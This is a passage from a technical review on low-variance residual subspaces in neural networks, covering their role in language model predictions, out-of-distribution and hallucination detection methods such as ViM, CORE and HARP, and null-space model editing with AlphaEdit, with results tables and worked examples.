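| Facts about cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Facts about sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
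| Facts about celebrities | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen, shuffling the dark directions severely damaged the model's use of the passage but barely affected factual recall. Shuffling just the last 64 directions lowered the NQ-Swap score to 0.63. The effect in Llama was much weaker, especially on ConflictQA. Shuffling made the remembered answer and an unrelated wrong answer more likely by almost the same amount, so it didn't specifically push the models back to their memory.

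Kuleshova and colleagues also changed the size of the dark component without shuffling it. The models used the passage more when the component was larger, up to a point in Llama, and less when it was smaller. They use this relationship to detect hallucinations. They don't yet know the mechanism, but suspect that the dark directions carry signals that guide where attention heads attend.

These experiments largely refute the idea that directions with small singular values are disposable. The unembedding matrix is only the last of many matrices that read the residual stream, and an attention head can respond strongly to a signal that is dark to the unembedding matrix. The dark components are also large. In the last layer, they have 58% of the full vector's length in Llama and 77% in Qwen, and supply 25% and 11% of the length of the logits, respectively.

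### Ranking directions by variance

Salfati instead ranked directions in GPT-2 by the variance of the activations. Salfati computed the principal components from 32 passages of 256 tokens each, then projected the residual stream at blocks 3 to 8 onto those with the highest variance. The rise in perplexity from 47 to 3,441 mentioned earlier came from keeping 8 of the 768 directions. Keeping 256, with 99.9% of the variance, still gave a perplexity of 145. Salfati is the only author and works at fraQtl, a company that develops compression methods, so independent replication would be valuable.

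A few first tokens can account for most of the total variance. This makes the variance figures less impressive, including the 90% held by two directions after block 3. When Delisle and Tan left out first tokens, the top direction's share of the variance in GPT-2 fell from 97% to 4%.

Suppose that first tokens account for 90% of the variance in Salfati's sample and that the two strongest directions capture all of that 90%. The remaining 10% is then ordinary variation between tokens. The third column gives the share of this ordinary variation that each projection would keep.

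| Directions kept | Share of all variance | Share of ordinary variation (if first tokens supply 90 points) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | about 50% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | about 90% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | about 99% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 100% | 47 |

On this assumption, keeping only eight directions discards half of the ordinary variation, which easily explains the most dramatic result. The figure of "95% of the variance" therefore greatly overstates how much that projection preserved. But keeping 256 directions would preserve 99% of the ordinary variation and still triple perplexity, so low-variance directions clearly contain information that GPT-2's predictions depend on.

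The first token's share of the total squared length also depends on the length of the text. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the first token's vector is about 14 times as long as a typical one, so its squared length is about 196 times as large. It therefore makes up about 43% of the total in a 256-token text (196 / (196 + 255)), but only about 9% in a 2,048-token text. The share also depends on the model's design. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's unusual length disappeared in a version of GPT-2 Medium without normalisation layers.

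First tokens also make it harder to use reconstruction error to measure damage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that GPT-2's first-token activations were particularly easy to reconstruct, relative to their size. But in the layers where the first token's vector was very long, substituting the reconstructions harmed predictions more at the first position than at others. A small relative error in such a long vector can still be a large error for the layers that use it.

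Salfati's explanation of the GPT-2 result is incomplete. Salfati added small amounts of noise, found roughly equal sensitivity in all 768 directions, and concluded that importance is spread broadly. But under the rule that importance equals variance times sensitivity, equal sensitivity would make importance as concentrated as variance, and the perplexity results show that it isn't. One possible reason is that, under the rule, the fixed difference between first tokens and the rest counts as information about the text.

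Salfati also compared the 128 highest-variance directions in Mistral 7B with the 128 that best predict the final block's output, and found a 4% overlap. If overlap means the average share of one subspace's directions that lies in the other, two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 3% (128/4,096). High variance was therefore almost useless for identifying the directions that predict the output, but this doesn't mean that predictive directions tend to have low variance.

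### Attention outputs and the residual stream

The low-variance tail is much easier to discard from the output of an attention layer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many directions different activations effectively occupy. They took the singular values sᵢ of the centred activations, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components, and divided each by their sum to get shares pᵢ. The effective rank is

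exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank equals the full number of dimensions if all the shares are equal, and 1 if one share is 1 and the rest are 0. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Much of the compression comes from the matrix that combines the outputs of a layer's attention heads, which shrinks some directions far more than others.

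In a second test, which measured the effect on predictions, Wang and colleagues set an activation in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B to zero, then restored its directions from strongest to weakest. Recovering 99% of the lost performance took 39.1% of the directions for attention outputs, 95.3% for feed-forward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. About 60% of the directions in this attention output could therefore be deleted with little effect on predictions, but almost none of those in the residual stream could.

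Wang and colleagues found that the residual stream occupies 90% of its dimensions, yet two directions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2. These results seem to conflict partly because they left out activations of extreme length, which would remove many first tokens. The measures also differ. Effective rank is based on standard deviations, so it gives a single dominant direction much less weight than a share of variance does. For example, if one of 4,096 directions has a standard deviation of 192 and the rest have 1, the first holds 90% of the variance, but the effective rank is still about 3,390, or 83% of the maximum.

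Attention outputs have low rank, but adding them to the residual stream can raise the stream's effective rank. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the stream before and after the attention and feed-forward blocks in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the stream is most compressed. Attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average, while the feed-forward block lowered it by 6.6%. Attention can have this effect if it adds to directions that were previously weak, which makes the stream more evenly spread across directions.

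### Why a needed feature can have little variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) investigated why a feature's variance may not reflect its importance. They trained networks whose correct computation they knew in advance. One small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The features were independent, each had its own output, and the network learned both perfectly.

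In the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more variance than the hard one. The top two principal components split the activations into two clusters by the easy feature and showed almost nothing of the hard one. Someone who kept only those components would have concluded that the network computed a single feature.

The hard feature was still present in weaker directions, and the network used it. Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference between activations with and without each feature, then added multiples of it to the activations or subtracted them. Moving along the hard feature's direction changed the network's answers about that feature, and affected its answers about the easy one only when the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard answers took smaller changes than flipping the easy ones, so the network was more sensitive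 along the direction with less variance.

Part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features came from the order in which the network learned them. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance along that feature kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Rare features also had less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Deleting low-variance directions could therefore remove a model's rarer and more complex abilities first, while leaving its performance on simple, common cases intact.

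These were small networks on artificial tasks, and the pattern had exceptions. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. In image classifiers, colour, the easiest feature to learn, accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, while shape, the hardest, accounted for the most in ResNets, which add each block's input to its output.

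## Reading the residual subspace as a warning signal

Low-variance directions can be useful for more than editing or compressing a model. A long residual can indicate that an input is unlike the training data, and finding such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. Classifiers need it because they can only choose among their own classes, even when none of them fits the input. Wang and colleagues, who developed the ViM detector, give the example of a model that confidently labels a photograph of a crab as "clapping".

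### Network traffic

The idea is older than today's neural networks. In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot applied it to two internet backbone networks in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*. They represented the traffic in each ten-minute interval as a vector with one number per link, 41 for one network and 49 for the other. Traffic on different links follows the same daily pattern, so three or four principal components captured most of the variance.

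They went through the components from strongest to weakest until they found one with a spike of at least three standard deviations. That component and all the weaker ones formed the residual subspace, which left the four strongest components for normal traffic. The method raised an alarm whenever the squared length of the residual exceeded a threshold. A surge between two cities may be small compared with the total traffic on each link, but it breaks the usual pattern and so lengthens the residual.

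In one week of data from Sprint's European network, the method caught all nine large anomalies and raised one false alarm in 999 normal intervals. In another week it caught seven of eleven, with no false alarms. Lakhina and colleagues also pointed out that the method misses any anomaly that lies entirely inside the principal subspace, because it leaves no residual.

*Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, 2007) found PCA-based anomaly detection hard to tune. Small changes in the number of components could change the false-alarm rate by a factor of three or more. A very large anomaly could also pull a principal component towards its own direction, so that the method treated the anomaly as normal traffic.

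### Virtual-logit matching

ViM (virtual-logit matching) applies the 2004 idea to image classifiers and combines the residual with the classifier's outputs. It adds an "unknown" class whose logit grows with the length of the residual. The classifier needs no retraining. Suppose its last layer computes the logits l = Wᵀx + b from an embedding x.

1. **Shift the origin.** Compute o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, and replace x with x′ = x − o. The logits are now Wᵀx′, with no separate constant b. This is exact if the classes' weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as classes.
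2. **Find the principal subspace.** Stack the shifted training embeddings as the rows of a matrix X and keep the top D eigenvectors of XᵀX. These capture variation around the new origin, not around the mean.
3. **Measure the residual.** Put the remaining eigenvectors into the columns of R. The residual is RRᵀx′, and its length is r = ‖RRᵀx′‖.
4. **Match the scales.** Divide the average largest logit in the training data by the average residual length to get α. The virtual logit is l₀ = αr.
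5. **Apply the softmax.** The score is the probability of the extra class, e^(l₀) / (e^(l₀) + Σ e^(lᵢ)).

Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits of 5 and 2, and α = 1.5. Without the extra class, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 95.3%, regardless of the residual.

| Residual length | Virtual logit | Probability of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.3% |
| 3.33 | 5 | 49% |
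| 4 | 6 | 72% |

These percentages are useful for ranking inputs, but they are not calibrated probabilities. If the average largest logit is 5, then α = 1.5 implies an average residual length of 3.33, so an ordinary input gets about 49%. In practice, an engineer would choose a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of familiar inputs.

Ranking by this score is equivalent to ranking by

αr − ln Σ e^(lᵢ).

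The second part, without its minus sign, is called the energy score and measures how strongly the input activates the known classes. An input looks unfamiliar if its residual is long, its logits are low, or both.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM in 2022 on classifiers for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives results for BiT, a convolutional network. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class mean after whitening.

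| Unfamiliar images | Energy | Residual length | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 81.09 | 97.66 | 97.33 | 98.92 |
| iNaturalist | 84.47 | 76.76 | 85.70 | 89.30 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.77 | 80.58 | 83.10 | 91.54 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59 | 81.57 | 80.37 | 83.87 |
| Average | 78.48 | 84.14 | 86.62 | 90.91 |

The combination beat both of its parts on every dataset. On a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on more data, its lead over Mahalanobis shrank to 0.21 percentage points (96.23% against 96.02%). On BiT, ViM still accepted 41% of the unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

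The residual did worst on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs. Their average residual length was 4.65, the shortest of the four sets, compared with 8.16 for textures. Wang and colleagues suggest that recognising them requires fine distinctions between classes, which residual length doesn't capture.

### Corrected tests

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, showed that many of the "unfamiliar" test images contained familiar objects. They inspected 400 images from each test set and found an object from an ImageNet class in 20.2% of ImageNet-O, 20.0% of the version of Textures used for ViM, 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of iNaturalist. In Places, another common test set, the figure was 59.5%. Good detectors score worse on such images because they correctly treat them as familiar.

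Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement test set, NINCO, from 5,879 images that they had checked one by one. On a pretrained ViT, ViM still clearly beat the standard baseline, the classifier's highest softmax probability. But it often failed on images that should have been easy. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images, and ViM failed several such tests on at least 21 of 26 models. With the pretrained ViT, the baseline rejected all the plain black, grey and white images, while ViM rejected the black ones but accepted 46% of the grey ones and all the white ones.

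A blank image may activate few of a network's features and so produce a short embedding with a short residual. That would explain why scores based on angles, which ignore length, failed several tests on only 7 of the 26 models. A residual score alone would be a poor safeguard against a broken or covered camera, which could produce a blank image.

How well residual scores work also depends on the type of network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 detectors in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. On ViTs pretrained and then fine-tuned, scores based on residuals or reconstruction errors were among the best at every degree of unfamiliarity. On convolutional networks trained from scratch, the best scores were mostly based on logits or on an embedding's position relative to the classes.

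Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this difference to neural collapse, the tendency of embeddings to cluster tightly around their class means while those means align with the classifier's weights. Their measure of misalignment between means and weights was 0.03–0.13 for the convolutional networks and 0.85–1.27 for the ViTs. Comparing an embedding with the classes reveals much of what is unusual about it when collapse is strong, but more information may remain outside the class directions when collapse is weak. The evidence is a correlation, and they did not test it by training networks with controlled amounts of collapse.

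Residual length can help identify unfamiliar images in convolutional networks. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) scaled all embeddings to length one and found that unfamiliar images still tended to have longer residuals in both a ViT and the convolutional network ResNet-50.

### Why residual scores fail

A warning score can fail because of the embeddings it is computed from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 trained on some of the classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The embeddings of one unseen class overlapped heavily with those of a class it was trained on. If two images have the same embedding, no score computed from the embedding can separate them.

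Irrelevant directions cause a different kind of error, because the residual subspace can have hundreds of dimensions and ordinary variation in many of them may hide a meaningful change in a few. The same study used the correct answers to select the most relevant features for a Mahalanobis score, which outperformed ViM. Nobody could make that selection in practice, but the result shows that the embeddings contained information ViM missed. ViM was about as good as plain Mahalanobis or worse, except on ResNets.

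The length of the residual also treats all its directions alike, even though some vary far more than others. Suppose two residual directions have variances of 1 and 0.01. A deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared length in either case, but it is half a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second. *MaRS* (2026) therefore divides each squared component by its variance, which gives 0.25 and 25. On medical microscope images, it measured the ratio of unfamiliar images' squared deviations to those of familiar images along each residual direction. This ratio was on average 1.64 times as large in the lowest-variance directions as in the higher-variance ones. As with whitening, however, small errors in estimating a tiny variance can greatly change the score.

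Scores that use the whole embedding can miss abnormalities in the residual subspace. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) examines detectors that measure the distance to the nearest training embedding. Noise from a faulty camera sensor mostly affects the residual subspace, where even an abnormal component is tiny compared with ordinary differences in the principal subspace. The paper proposes scoring the two subspaces separately and then combining the scores.

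### Using the residual's direction

Two residuals of the same length can point in completely different directions. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, use this difference. They take the weight vector w of the class that the network predicts and split the embedding z into a part along w and a remainder:

z∥ = (zᵀw / ‖w‖²) w,  z⊥ = z − z∥.

In ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues' "residual" z⊥ covers 2,047 of the 2,048 dimensions, so it is not confined to the low-variance subspace. Their description of it as the part that the classifier discards is true only for the predicted class's logit, because the other logits can still depend on it.

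For each class, the method averages z⊥ over some training images to get a typical direction. A new input's score is the cosine between its z⊥ and the typical direction for its predicted class. Suppose w = (1, 0, 0) and the typical direction is (0, 1, 0). The embeddings (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) have the same logit for that class and the same residual length, 2. Their scores are 1 and 0, so only the second looks unfamiliar.

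The full method, called CORE, standardises this cosine and the energy score, then adds them. The table gives each network's average AUROC over eight sets of unfamiliar images.

| Network and training data | Energy | ViM | Direction only | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 82.4 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
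| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.3 | 77.4 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Average | 80.6 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 |

CORE had the highest average of the 17 methods tested, at 84.9%, but it led the runner-up, a Mahalanobis score on normalised embeddings, by only 1.3 points. CORE needed only about 13 training images per class on ImageNet. More data helped ViM little on the ViT, where using the whole training set raised its score from 77.4% to 78.1%.

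The ImageNet averages also include seriously contaminated test sets. For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues had found familiar objects in 41.6% of SSB-Hard. On the cleaner NINCO images, with the Swin network, CORE and the runner-up both scored 90.9%, and ViM scored 88.1%. At least for this network, CORE still outperforms ViM on clean data, but it no longer outperforms the best alternative.

CORE works less well when the unfamiliar classes closely resemble the familiar ones. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, it scored 77.4%, about two points below the best method. Yang and colleagues attribute this to similar classes having similar residual directions.

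### Hallucinations and the "reasoning subspace"

A language model's false answers are harder to detect, because the question may be ordinary. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of them in the directions that barely affect the unembedding matrix's output. This is the same kind of subspace as Llama 2's dark subspace, and *HARP* finds it in the same way. It keeps about 5% of the directions and calls their span the "reasoning subspace".

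For each token of an answer, HARP projects the last layer's vector onto these directions and passes the resulting numbers to a small two-layer neural network. The network gives each token a hallucination score between 0 and 1, and the highest of these is the answer's score. The network learns which patterns accompany false answers from examples labelled true or false, whereas ViM treats a long component as suspicious.

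On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, HARP reached an AUROC of 92.8% with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 92.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. The best competing methods reached 85.3% and 76.3%. This isn't an even contest, since most of those methods, such as measuring how uncertain a model is or how much its answers vary, do not learn from labelled answers. A fairer comparison gives the same kind of detector an equal number of other features:

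| Features for the detector | Qwen, NQ Open | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Llama, NQ Open | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprojected coordinates | 62.9 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 73.5 |
| Random singular directions | 67.6 | 68.6 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| Weakest singular directions | 84.0 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 88.5 |

The weakest directions beat the better of the two alternatives by 13 to 19 points, which is good evidence that they contain useful information about errors. The table doesn't include a detector trained on the entire vector, so it doesn't show whether the other 95% of the directions would add anything.

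The choice of test questions may also have helped the detector. Hu and colleagues trained it on some of the questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in several attempts. They tested it on the rest of those questions and on all the questions that the model had never answered correctly. A detector that only recognised difficult questions would do fairly well on this mixture, even if it could not tell a true answer from a false one to the same question.

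This evidence does not justify the name "reasoning subspace". Hu and colleagues start from directions with singular values of exactly zero. A component along such a direction cannot affect the logits, so they infer that it must hold intermediate reasoning instead of the content of the output. They acknowledge that exact zeros are rare in practice and use the smallest 5% of singular values instead. But components along such directions can be large enough to contribute noticeably to the logits, as Kuleshova and colleagues' measurements of the dark subspace showed.

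Hu and colleagues replied by deleting these components just before the unembedding, and found that the model's chosen tokens kept their top rankings. This shows that the components rarely decide the next token, but they may still affect the logits, since a token can keep its rank while its score changes.

Even exact zeros would show only that the unembedding matrix doesn't use the subspace, not that the subspace contains reasoning. The same kind of subspace also holds the attention sink and signals that help a model use a passage in its prompt, neither of which is a chain of reasoning. Most of the test questions also had short factual answers and did not require several steps of inference.

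Hu and colleagues report one experiment on what the directions do. They asked a Qwen model for the capital of Epsilon, an invented city, and it answered "Kaiyuan". When they deleted between 8 and 64 of the weak directions at layer 22 or 23, the model mostly said that it lacked the information. Deleting 64 at layer 1 produced another invented capital, "Elea". They present this as a demonstration, and a single question can't show whether the deletion reduces false answers or just makes the model refuse more often. The evidence supports a more modest name for these directions, "directions that the unembedding nearly ignores".

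### Classifiers for noisy data

A residual can also separate two known classes. *FINDER* (Murphy, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way on scientific measurements with few samples or a lot of noise. The geometry is the same as for neural embeddings, though the data are different. The method centres the data on the mean of class A, projects out A's principal subspace and trains a classifier on what remains of both classes.

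This can work because class A's small variance in the residual subspace limits how many of its members can have long residuals. If its variances there add up to t, at most a fraction t/s of its members can have a squared residual of s or more. With t = 0.5, at most 5% can have a squared residual of 10 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. Class B has no such limit, so its members may have much longer residuals. The bound is usually loose, and it doesn't guarantee that the classes differ. If they vary in the same way in the same directions, the residual will not separate them.

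The simplest version of FINDER uses the whole residual subspace, as Lakhina and colleagues did. Other versions select the residual directions in which class B varies most or least. Murphy and colleagues tried several versions on the levels of 146 blood proteins in 54 healthy people, 96 people with Alzheimer's disease and 346 with mild cognitive impairment. They removed five principal directions and trained support vector machines, a standard classifier, on the rest.

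| Comparison | Best standard classifier | Best FINDER version |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's and healthy | 0.789 | 0.913 |
| Alzheimer's and impairment | 0.790 | 0.889 |
| Healthy and impairment | 0.910 | 0.970 |

The scores are AUROCs on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvements are large, but the FINDER figures are the best across several versions and many sizes of residual subspace. Choosing the best result after seeing the scores makes FINDER look better than it would on new patients.

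The second test was to detect deforestation in satellite images of a 92-kilometre square of the Amazon. FINDER combined with radar data classified 94.2% of 1,000 checked points correctly after 71 days of optical training images. An established method reached 93.5% after 130 days. Since 740 of the points were intact forest, calling everything forest would have scored 74%. The main benefit was the shorter training period, which is valuable where clouds hide the ground for much of the year.

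Murphy and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks when data are clean or plentiful. They also have no reliable rule for choosing how many directions to remove, the same difficulty Ringberg and colleagues found with network traffic.

### The cost of deletion

Deleting the residual subspace makes every residual zero. In the ViM example, the virtual logit would then be zero for both the ordinary input and the unusual one. If the other logits stayed at 5 and 2, both inputs would get an "unknown" probability of 0.6%, instead of the original 1.3% and 72%. ViM would be left with only the energy score, which averaged 78.48% on BiT, compared with 90.91% for the combination. HARP's detector would receive only zeros for every token, true or false.

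Someone who checked only the model's usual outputs might not notice the loss. Hu and colleagues' deletion before the unembedding did not change the top tokens, but it removed exactly the components their detector uses.

Deleting the residual can, however, improve other detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected embeddings onto their principal subspace before scoring them. On convolutional networks, the Mahalanobis score improved in 50 of 64 comparisons, probably because the projection removed directions that contributed mostly noise. On ViTs, the projection slightly improved many logit-based scores.

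An engineer can get these gains without permanently discarding the residual, by computing one score from the filtered embedding and another from the original. The residual can't be recovered if a system stores only compressed embeddings, or if someone builds the projection into the model's weights. ViM needs only the residual's length, so a system could record that one number per input before deleting the residual. HARP needs the individual components, about 200 numbers per token.

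## Confining edits of a model to directions its knowledge does not use

A language model's facts go out of date, and retraining the whole model to correct a few of them is expensive. Model editing instead changes a small share of the weights directly, but this can also disturb other facts, and the damage can build up over many edits. One way to limit the damage is to restrict each edit to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, as in the DP construction described earlier. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) built an influential editor on this idea and proved that it leaves old knowledge unchanged. The proof requires an exact null space, which real models turn out not to have.

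### Keys, values and the least-squares edit

AlphaEdit changes feed-forward blocks, also called MLP layers. Each block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Editing methods treat W as a memory that maps a key, the input vector k, to a value, the output v = Wk. In "The latest Olympic Game was held in Paris", the key encodes the subject and the relation ("was held in"), and the value encodes "Paris". These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention heads.

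Put the keys of the new facts into the columns of a matrix K₁, and the values they should produce into V₁. The task is to find a change Δ such that (W + Δ)K₁ ≈ V₁. Put a sample of keys to preserve into K₀, with their current values V₀ = WK₀. MEMIT, an earlier editor, balances the two aims by least squares. It minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₁‖ΔK₀‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ₁ sets the weight of preservation. The solution is

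Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the error that the edit has to correct.

Researchers usually estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts because nobody can list everything a model knows. K₀ then has 100,000 columns, but K₀K₀ᵀ is a smaller square matrix with one row and one column per key dimension (14,336 in Llama 3 8B). It resembles the covariance matrix C, but measures variation around zero instead of the mean. Each of its eigenvalues shows how strongly the preserved keys use the corresponding direction.

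### The null-space projector

AlphaEdit drops the preservation term and replaces Δ with ΔP, where P projects onto directions that the preserved keys do not use. The proof has three steps:

1. Let u be an eigenvector of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero. Then ‖K₀ᵀu‖² = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = 0, so every preserved key has a component of zero along u.
2. Put all such eigenvectors into the columns of Û, and let P = ÛÛᵀ. Every preserved key is perpendicular to every column of Û, so PK₀ = 0.
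3. The edited layer then gives (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀ = V₀.

If P keeps only eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are exactly zero, the old outputs stay the same whatever Δ is. But eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Fang and colleagues keep every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is below 0.01. Their released code uses 0.02, according to *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026). P therefore projects onto a residual subspace, and the old outputs stay only approximately the same.

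A small example shows both the benefit and the risk. Suppose keys have two components, the preserved keys all lie along the first, and the layer has a single output. An edit must raise the output for the key (3, 1) by 5. The smallest weight change that does this is (1.5, 0.5), which also raises the output for the preserved key (2, 0) by 3. The projected edit can use only the second component, so it must be (0, 5), which does not change the preserved key's output. However, this edit is about three times as long as the first, and even a small second component in an old key can noticeably change its output. For an old key of (2, 0.1), the output changes by 0.5.

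The full method also penalises the size of the update and any change to facts from earlier edits, whose keys form a matrix K_p:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹.

The size penalty λ and the history term K_pK_pᵀ look like details, but later studies suggest that they do much of the work.

### The original results and a reproduction

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the main experiments with the released code. Both studies used CounterFact, a collection of false facts for a model to adopt. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same measure for reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects for which the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer. The table gives percentages after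 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit, reproduction | 99.25 | 93.40 | 68.96 |
| GPT-J 6B | Unedited | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
| GPT-J 6B | MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
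| GPT-J 6B | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |
| GPT-J 6B | AlphaEdit, reproduction | 99.80 | 96.05 | 75.70 |

The reproduction matches the original closely. AlphaEdit's large lead in efficacy on Llama 3 comes mostly from MEMIT's poor result there, since the two methods perform almost equally on GPT-J. Specificity on Llama 3 fell by more than 20 points, so even the original results show considerable damage to neighbouring facts. Fang and colleagues also tested general ability on six language tasks and found that it held steady up to 3,000 edits.

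Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits. Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. At 5,000 edits, Llama 3 scored 49.02% on efficacy, 49.74% on generalisation and 49.49% on specificity. Each measure compares the probabilities of two answers, so random guessing would score about 50% on all three.

General ability also declined. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from over 0.8 to below 0.1. The model's refusals also became less reliable, and its score on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

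Even at 2,000 edits, a model with high efficacy may no longer generate coherent text. The reproduction could not match the original scores for fluency and consistency, and its edited models produced incoherent text. A fault in the released text-generation code seems to explain part of this. When Suresh and Hariharan replaced that code, the unedited models came closer to their published scores, but the edited models still produced incoherent text, for reasons that remain unknown.

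On newer models, efficacy after 2,000 edits reached 99.80% for Qwen2.5-3B and 97.45% for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 45.25% for Gemma 2 2B and 48.85% for Phi-3. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, which may prevent an edit from changing the stream by the intended amount. Phi-3 is a poor test of the projector because the unedited model already scored 46.35% and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in this evaluation.

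A confined edit can also fail to change answers that it should change. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to edit Llama 3.1 8B in English, then tested the edits in other languages. Efficacy was 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi and 54.1% in Urdu. A Hindi prompt produces a different key, and less than 8% of the edit's effect carries over to it. The change in value needed for the right Hindi answer also points in a different direction from the English one. The projector acts only on keys, so it can't correct the mismatch in values.

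### Small leaks that accumulate

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) attributes the long-run failure to the approximate null space. K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so all its eigenvalues are positive and its true null space contains only the zero vector. An edit confined to that space would change nothing. AlphaEdit can make edits only because it treats small eigenvalues as zero, so every edit slightly changes old outputs.

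To see how leaks add up, take K₀K₀ᵀ as an average over the preserved keys. Each eigenvalue is then a second moment, the mean square of the keys' components along that direction. A direction with a second moment of 0.015 falls below the threshold of 0.02, so P leaves it open to edits. An edit of size 0.01 along it changes old outputs by

0.01² × 0.015 = 0.0000015

in mean square, which is negligible. If 2,000 such edits all push the same way, their total size is 20 and the change is 20² × 0.015 = 6, four million times as large. If the edits were unrelated to one another, the change would average only 0.003. The damage therefore depends on how far successive edits line up.

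Liu and colleagues measured the total change in the preserved outputs as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit's change grew steadily over 2,000 edits and was often larger than MEMIT's, even though MEMIT has no projector. The penalty settings in their experiments, λ₁ = 15,000 for MEMIT and λ = 10 for AlphaEdit, may explain why. The table shows the penalty each method applies to an edit of size 1 along directions that the preserved keys use to different degrees.

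| Second moment of direction | MEMIT's penalty | AlphaEdit's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,500 | Edit forbidden |
| 0.015 | 225 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1.5 | 10 |

AlphaEdit fully protects old knowledge in directions whose second moment is above the threshold, and protects all directions below it equally and only mildly. For directions with second moments between about 0.0007 and 0.02, it protects old knowledge less than MEMIT does.

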